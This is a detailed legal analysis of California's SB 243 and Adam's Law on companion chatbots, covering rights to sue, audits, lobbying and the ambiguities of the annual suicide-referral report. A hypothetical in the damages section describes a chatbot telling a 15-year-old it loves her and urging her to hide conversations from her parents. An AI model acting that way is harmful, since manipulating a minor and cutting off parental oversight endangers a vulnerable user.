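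A plaintiff could reasonably reply that the legislature left the right to sue in place, wanted to give children more protection, and declared the new remedies cumulative. Courts also treat a statute as continuing when the legislature repeals it and re-enacts substantially the same rule. That argument is strongest for the AI disclosure, because Adam's Law contains a similar notice. It is weaker for the three-hour interval, which has no equivalent in Adam's Law, and the six-month gap weakens it for both. No court has yet ruled on the question for SB 243. Negligence claims over the same events would survive, because they never depended on the statute.

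### Two rights to sue

Adam's Law gives children a second right to sue, with a longer list of duties behind it and a higher threshold for harm.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Private plaintiffs | Any injured person | A child, or a parent or guardian acting for the child |
| Duties they can sue over | Any in the chapter | Crisis protocol; usage safeguards; default settings and parental controls; AI notices; measures against harmful outputs |
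| Harm required | Injury in fact | Actual harm: financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must be serious emotional distress |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages only |
| Legal fees for a successful plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties public prosecutors can seek | Up to $2,500 per violation, through the Unfair Competition Law | Up to $5,000 (negligent) or $15,000 (intentional) per affected child for each violation |
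| Private suits under the Unfair Competition Law | Open to people who lost money or property | None |
| Conduct covered | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 July 2027 for private suits |

Families cannot sue over the rest of the new chapter, which includes risk assessments, audits, age checks, limits on advertising and the duty to preserve a child's conversations after serious self-harm. They also cannot always sue over a missing alert, because when a threat is credible and imminent, the crisis protocol lets the operator either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, instead reports that an operator must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

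"Serious emotional distress" is an established term in California. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), the state's Supreme Court described it as distress that a normally constituted, reasonable person could not adequately cope with. This standard excludes much of the ordinary upset that might count as injury in fact under SB 243.

In a hypothetical case from October 2027, a 15-year-old tells a chatbot in ten conversations that she wants to die. The operator has no working protocol and never refers her to a crisis line. She becomes anxious and misses school, and her therapy costs $900. If she proves that the missing referrals caused this harm, she can recover $1,000 under SB 243, or $10,000 if a court counts each conversation as a violation. Under Adam's Law, she recovers nothing unless her distress qualifies as serious, because $900 is below the financial threshold. A district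 attorney could seek a penalty of up to $5,000, or $15,000 if the breach was intentional, but the money would go to the district attorney's office.

Suppose she then harms herself and her losses come to $80,000. She could recover that amount under either statute, but only once. Adam's Law adds the most when the operator sent every referral but the chatbot told her it loved her and urged her to hide their conversations from her parents. SB 243 has no rule against either, but Adam's Law requires the operator to take reasonable measures to prevent both. She could therefore sue if the operator took none and she suffered actual harm as a result.

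Public penalties could far exceed private awards. A negligent violation that affected 1,000 children would expose an operator to as much as $5 million, and an intentional one to $15 million, without proof that each child was harmed. An injured child, a parent acting for the child, or the Attorney General can seek an injunction under Adam's Law, but other public prosecutors cannot. Local prosecutors can probably still get one through the Unfair Competition Law, because the new chapter bars only private suits under that law.

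### What the final text left out

The June draft let both prosecutors and injured children seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. The final text does not mention punitive damages, but it still allows "any other relief the court deems proper". In *Commodore Home Systems v. Superior Court* (1982), the California Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under an employment statute that did not mention them. But the court made an exception for cases where the legislature intended to exclude them, and the legislature's removal of punitive damages from this bill is good evidence that it did. A family could still seek them by adding a negligence or product liability claim and proving malice, oppression or fraud.

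Earlier drafts of Adam's Law also made each missed AI notice to a child a "discrete violation", but the enacted law has no such clause. Operators sued under SB 243 may argue that the drafts show legislators could have written a similar clause into SB 243 in 2025 if they had wanted to multiply violations. However, a draft written a year later is weak evidence of what SB 243 means.

The other large provision lost was an annual public report by the Attorney General, which from 2028 would have summarised every audit and given compliance rates, trends and recommendations. Cost may have been a factor, since the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described the yearly expense as "major". The Attorney General must still set up a channel for public complaints about chatbots by 1 January 2028.

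### The return of independent audits

Padilla had removed independent audits from SB 243 in September 2025. Under Adam's Law, an operator that allows child users must have its chatbot audited by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later. The chatbot must be audited again every two years, rather than every year as in the June draft, and before any substantial modification that the operator's own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt until 2032, including most makers of specialised companion apps.

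The public will see only a summary of each audit. An operator must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit report, and post a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with reasonable redactions, and must keep it confidential except when using it for enforcement. The June draft would also have let qualified researchers see the reports under confidentiality agreements.

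The law contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Both versions have the same dates, confidentiality rules and revenue threshold, but the one that applies without AB 1405 adds its own rules on auditors' independence and competence.

These audits are narrower than those proposed in the drafts of SB 243. They test only compliance with Adam's Law, so no outsider has to check an operator's suicide protocol for adults or the figures it sends to the Office of Suicide Prevention.

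### Who wanted what

Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Encode, an AI policy group, supported the bill. Common Sense Media had begun the year working with OpenAI on a ballot measure about children and chatbots. The two put the measure on hold after other child-safety and technology groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature. Adam Raine's parents called the final bill "a serious and much needed step forward".

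In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) listed the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego as an opponent. By June the institute was offering its support if Padilla copied the stronger enforcement terms of S 9051, a New York bill. Under the most important of those terms, if a child harmed herself after a chatbot encouraged her to, courts would presume that the chatbot caused the injury unless the operator proved otherwise. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary warned that this might make courts appear to favour one side, and Padilla left it out. Its absence probably matters more to families than the loss of punitive damages, because causation is the hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove.

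Industry groups asked the legislature to wait. TechNet argued that there was no evidence yet on how SB 243 was working, and that the two laws together would create three overlapping routes to court. It also objected to the return of audits, which lawmakers had dropped a year earlier. In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), five trade groups called the liability provisions "excessively punitive" and doubted that auditors could judge a chatbot's emotional effect on children. The letter also gives July 2027 as SB 243's start date, but only the reporting requirement starts then. The groups' objection about scale was stronger, since a single faulty notice could have produced thousands of violations under the April draft. The final text met several of their objections by removing punitive damages, making audits less frequent and setting minimum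 levels of harm.

OpenAI endorsed the bill on 28 August, the day of its last amendments. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026) lists the requirements the company strongly supports, which include independent audits but not the right to sue. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) treats the company's part in the negotiations as a change in its approach to state regulation. Gizmodo found it unclear whether Altman had any role in the late changes.

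### SB 300, Congress and other states

Another Padilla bill, SB 300, would have strengthened the duties Adam's Law deleted. According to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), which reproduces the text, operators would have had to prevent sexually explicit material for known minors, rather than just take reasonable measures against it. The rule would also have covered written material as well as images. The bill's official digest describes a test of constructive knowledge, meaning what an operator should have known, but the text requires actual knowledge. The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 to 0 in January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026). The Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, a day before passing Adam's Law, and the session ended without a final vote.

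Congress could override the report and the right to sue. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for federal legislation to displace many of them. The order exempts child-safety laws from the proposed legislation. This exemption would protect Adam's Law better than SB 243, whose report and right to sue cover users of every age. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, and at the end of August 2026 O'Leary still referred to "the absence of federal action".

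Other states have moved faster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures during the year. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape such rules to exempt some of their key products.

Oregon's SB 1546, a 2026 law, creates a right to sue much like California's, under which an injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington's HB 2225, also from 2026, requires a yearly count of crisis referrals, as California's law does, but operators publish it on their own websites instead of reporting it to a state office. An operator that serves both Washington and California would therefore have to keep such a count even if a court struck down California's reporting duty.

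## The annual report due from July 2027

Operators' first reports under SB 243, filed in 2027, will give the number of referral notices they issued in 2026, because section 22603 requires the count for the preceding calendar year. Operators first had to send these notices in 2026, and an operator that kept no count from the start of that year may be unable to reconstruct one. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the period as "the preceding year", which readers could mistake for the twelve months before filing.

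### What goes into the report

The number of notices is the only figure an operator must supply. The operator must also describe how it detects, removes and responds to users' suicidal ideation. The section doesn't explain what an operator should remove, and the word "remove" suits a public social media post better than a private conversation.

The other description covers protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this wording would rule out a sympathetic reply that encourages someone to call a crisis line. OpenAI trains its models to give such replies, so it would have to explain that it prohibits only harmful responses about suicide.

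Subdivision (b) bars personal information from the report and limits it to "only the information listed". This excludes useful context, such as how many users an operator has and how many people contacted a crisis line after seeing a notice. An operator could probably mention its software's error rate when describing how it detects suicidal ideation, but it doesn't have to.

Under subdivision (c), the Office of Suicide Prevention must post "data from a report" on its website. The section sets no deadline for posting.

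Subdivision (d) requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the statute gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health* treats the requirement as part of the protocols for the chatbot's own responses, but it is separate in the enacted text. The requirement has no start date, so a plaintiff could argue that operators have had to use such methods since January 2026, though its position in the reporting section suggests otherwise. The methods affect the report only because software must recognise suicidal thoughts before it can send a notice.

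### What the text leaves open

The section sets no filing deadline. "Beginning July 1, 2027" and "annually" could mean a report on each 1 July, or one at any time in the following twelve months. Because each report covers the preceding calendar year, an operator following the second reading could first file in January 2028 and never report on 2026. The section also doesn't prescribe a form, so operators could lay out their reports differently.

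The chapter also does not make clear whether the count covers notices worldwide or only those to people in California. Its definition of an operator refers to users in California, but it does not define "user". In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court restated the presumption that the state's statutes do not apply to events elsewhere, which favours counting only notices to people in California. But a worldwide total may be easier for a company to produce, and the company does not have to state in the report which count it used.

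Repeated notices to one user should each count, because the section requires operators to report the "number of times" they issued one. Deciding what counts as a single notice is harder. Operators could in good faith count differently when a banner stays on the screen for ten messages, or when a chatbot mentions a hotline in its reply while the app displays a separate pop-up.

The duty to post "data" might cover only the numbers, or it might also cover the protocol descriptions. The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) refers to "critical data on protocols and referrals", which suggests that the department plans to count both as data. If the department posted only the numbers, anyone could request the descriptions under the state's public records law. SB 243 does not make them confidential, although a company might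 claim that they contain trade secrets.

Adam's Law adds a separate duty to refer children to crisis services from July 2027. Under Section 22603, operators count only notices issued "pursuant to Section 22602", SB 243's protocol duty. That duty covers users of every age, so most notices to children will satisfy both statutes and should count, but an operator could record them as Adam's Law referrals and leave them out. Some notices will fall under Adam's Law alone, because the text that the California State Assembly approved does not require a child to express suicidal thoughts before being referred. The 2026 figures are unaffected, but later totals could fall just because an operator relabelled its notices.

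### Two operators with the same number of users at risk

Suppose that operators A and B each host 1,000 conversations in a year in which a user shows real signs of suicidal risk. A's software detects 900 of them and shows the notice once in each. B's software detects 200 and shows the notice six times in each.

| | A | B | B with fewer repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
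| Conversations detected | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| Notices in each | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| At-risk conversations with no notice | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| Total in the annual report | 900 | 1,200 | 600 |

Readers who think a high total means good protection would prefer B, even though it missed 800 conversations. Those who think a low total means a safer product would prefer A, but only because B happened to show each notice six times. If B showed each notice three times, its total would fall to 600 and they would choose B, although its software had detected nothing more.

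The reported total can be written as

N = C × d × r + F

where C is the number of at-risk conversations, d the share that the software detects, r the average number of notices in each detected conversation, and F the number of notices sent to people who were not at risk. The report gives N and leaves the other four unknown.

Knowing how many users each company has would help readers compare them, but would not be enough. If A has 1 million users and B has 2 million, A issued 0.9 notices per 1,000 users and B issued 0.6. If B has 500,000 users, its rate is 2.4. Readers could not tell from either of B's rates that it missed four fifths of the people at risk.

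Even detection rates wouldn't show which operator did more good. If 2% of the people A notified contacted a crisis line, that would be 18 people, assuming one conversation per person. If B's notices were better written and 15% of its 200 recipients contacted one, that would be 30. A safety ranking therefore also needs data on outcomes, which operators seldom have.

A very low total could still be informative. If a companion app with a million regular users reported a dozen notices for a year, its detection software would probably be faulty.

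### How well software detects suicidal thoughts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of another chatbot bill, converts OpenAI's separate 0.07% figure for possible psychosis or mania into 560,000 people, which implies about 800 million weekly users. Of that total, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

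One notice a week to each of these users would total about 62 million notices a year worldwide. If one user in 50 lived in California, the Californian total would be about 1.25 million, so the reported figure could differ fiftyfold depending on whether the report covers all users or only those in California, a question that remains unanswered. The actual number of notices may be higher, because SB 243 requires a notice for any expression of suicidal ideation or self-harm, while the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

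These are estimates from OpenAI's own detection system. The company warned that they might change materially as its methods developed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. Reports to the state may also not be comparable from year to year if operators change their software.

OpenAI also describes a trade-off between recall, the share of genuine cases that a system detects, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are genuine. It gives no figure for either, but invented ones show why the trade-off matters for the count. Among 1 million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people at risk:

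- A sensitive system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It sends notices to 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 others, 11,335 in all.
- A cautious system detects 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It sends notices to 900 people at risk and about 1,000 others, 1,900 in all.

The sensitive system reaches 450 more people at risk, and its operator reports about six times as many notices. An operator might reasonably choose it, since showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. But a newspaper that counted each notice as a suicidal user would make that operator's product look far more dangerous.

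Independent tests have found that chatbots vary widely in how they respond. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbots increasingly serious messages based on a clinical scale of suicide risk. The researchers rated 15 chatbots marginal and 14 inadequate, and none of the responses met their full criteria for adequacy. Common failures included not giving emergency contact details. The scripted messages were fairly explicit, so the results don't show how often software misses hints scattered through a long conversation.

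OpenAI's tests also mostly measured responses. In automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's responses complied with the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. The mental health clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether a reply was desirable, not whether a user was suicidal, but their disagreement shows how hard it is to set a standard for testing software.

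Clinical screening works differently from classifying text. The California Department of Public Health's *Establishing the Office of Suicide Prevention* (2021) mentions the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, four questions from the National Institute of Mental Health that the department helped circulate to front-line health workers in 2020. *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (Horowitz et al., 2012) reports a test of the questions on 524 emergency department patients aged 10 to 21. They identified 97% of the patients whom a longer questionnaire classed as at risk and correctly cleared 88% of the others.

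A clinician asks every patient the same direct questions and can follow up on the answers, but a text classifier has only what the user types, which may be a joke, a short story or a question about a worried friend. If the user never raises the subject, it has nothing relevant to analyse. The accuracy of the four questions in a hospital cannot be assumed to hold for a classifier, or even for a chatbot that asks them, because people may answer a machine differently.

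An operator could most easily defend a method as "evidence-based" if it had tested its software against clinicians' judgements of real conversations and kept the results. An untested list of keywords would be hard to defend. The operator might also have the chatbot ask screening questions once the software detected a warning sign.

Human reviewers cannot make up for weak software at this scale. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. The count under section 22603 includes notices to users but not alerts to their families, so it would not reflect failures like the one described in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

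### The office and its preparations

The Office of Suicide Prevention, which will receive the reports, works on prevention and has no record of regulating companies. FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* (2025) reproduces the statute that authorises the Department of Public Health to establish the office and lists what the office "may" do. It can work on data and prevention policies, give technical advice, bring experts together and report on progress in reducing suicide. The list includes no power to inspect a company, demand its records or fine it.

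In 2021 the California Department of Public Health requested five positions and $780,235 a year to set up the office. The branch that houses it also had a federal suicide prevention grant of $900,000 a year, which funded three positions and was due to end in August 2025. According to the department's *Year 3 Highlights* (2024), between July 2023 and June 2024 the office published data on suicide and self-harm, answered 20 data requests, ran a youth campaign and bought about 3,350 gun lock-boxes for 37 tribal entities.

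Staff at the Office of Suicide Prevention usually work with death records and emergency department data, which can show who was harmed, where and how. The chatbot reports will give an annual total of notices without ages, counties or dates within the year, so the office will be unable to compare it with local changes in suicide or self-harm.

In August 2025, the Assembly's fiscal staff estimated that the office's costs would be "minor and absorbable." They were assessing the July draft, which did not require protocol descriptions. The Assembly's floor analysis repeated the estimate in September, after amendments had added that requirement. The estimate is still plausible if the office only receives the documents and posts them online. It did not cover the larger job of reading dozens of protocols closely or checking whether the numbers are true.

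In 2026, legislators considered requiring operators to send the office a second chatbot report. AB 1988, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, would have required a chatbot to pause after a user's second "credible crisis expression" in 72 hours until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Operators would have reported on these pauses annually from 2028. The bill would also have required them to analyse context and not rely on keywords alone, a more specific standard than SB 243's "evidence-based methods". The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026) described the department's costs as "negligible". The bill cleared its first two committees without opposition. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) records that its final Senate committee hearing was cancelled in June at her request, and the bill did not advance further.

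The Assembly Committee on Health noted that the department could close the office or merge it into another unit without new legislation, because the law only authorises the office's existence. This weakness also affects SB 243, which names no alternative recipient for the reports. Closure seems unlikely while the office has a statutory duty to post the data, but a merger could lead to arguments over where operators should send their reports.

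The department described its plans on 24 November 2025. It said it would review the data "for further policy recommendations" and track what kind of suicide prevention guidance chatbots gave and how often. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published a reporting form or instructions, although operators were already eleven months into the first year they would have to report on. It could still issue voluntary guidance on matters such as repeated notices and location. Binding rules would probably require formal rule-making with public comment, which would be difficult to finish by July.

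### Missing and false reports

SB 243 sets no penalty for an operator that reports late, reports a false number or never reports. The office would notice a missing report for ChatGPT, but it might not notice one for a small companion app, because operators do not have to register with the state and the statute covers companies of every size.

Few users could show that a missing report injured them, but a false report would be slightly easier to sue over. Suppose a father reads on the office's website that an app detects suicidal messages and buys a subscription for that reason. If the operator knew the app did not detect them, he could argue that the false report cost him money and claim the $1,000 minimum, though few people are likely to choose a chatbot this way.

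Public prosecutors are better placed to enforce the reporting requirement under the Unfair Competition Law because they need not show injury. But one missing annual report would probably count as one violation, and a penalty of up to $2,500 would mean little to a large company. An injunction would be more effective, because a company that disobeyed a court order to file could face sanctions for contempt. An operator might raise the compelled-speech defence, mainly against an order to describe its protocols.

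A deliberately false report might also be a crime. Section 115 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" in a public office, though a court would have to decide whether the term includes this kind of report. SB 243 does not require anyone to sign the report under oath, whereas Adam's Law requires the lead auditor to certify the audit under penalty of perjury.

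Proving that a reported number is false requires access to the company's records. The Attorney General can subpoena them. Families suing over a death could also seek the logs of referral notices in pretrial discovery and compare them with the operator's report to the state. An employee might also come forward.

If the office received the reports but failed to post the data, a member of the public could ask a court to order the office to post it. California courts can compel officials to carry out a clear legal duty, and if the duty is public, they often let people sue even without a personal stake in the outcome.
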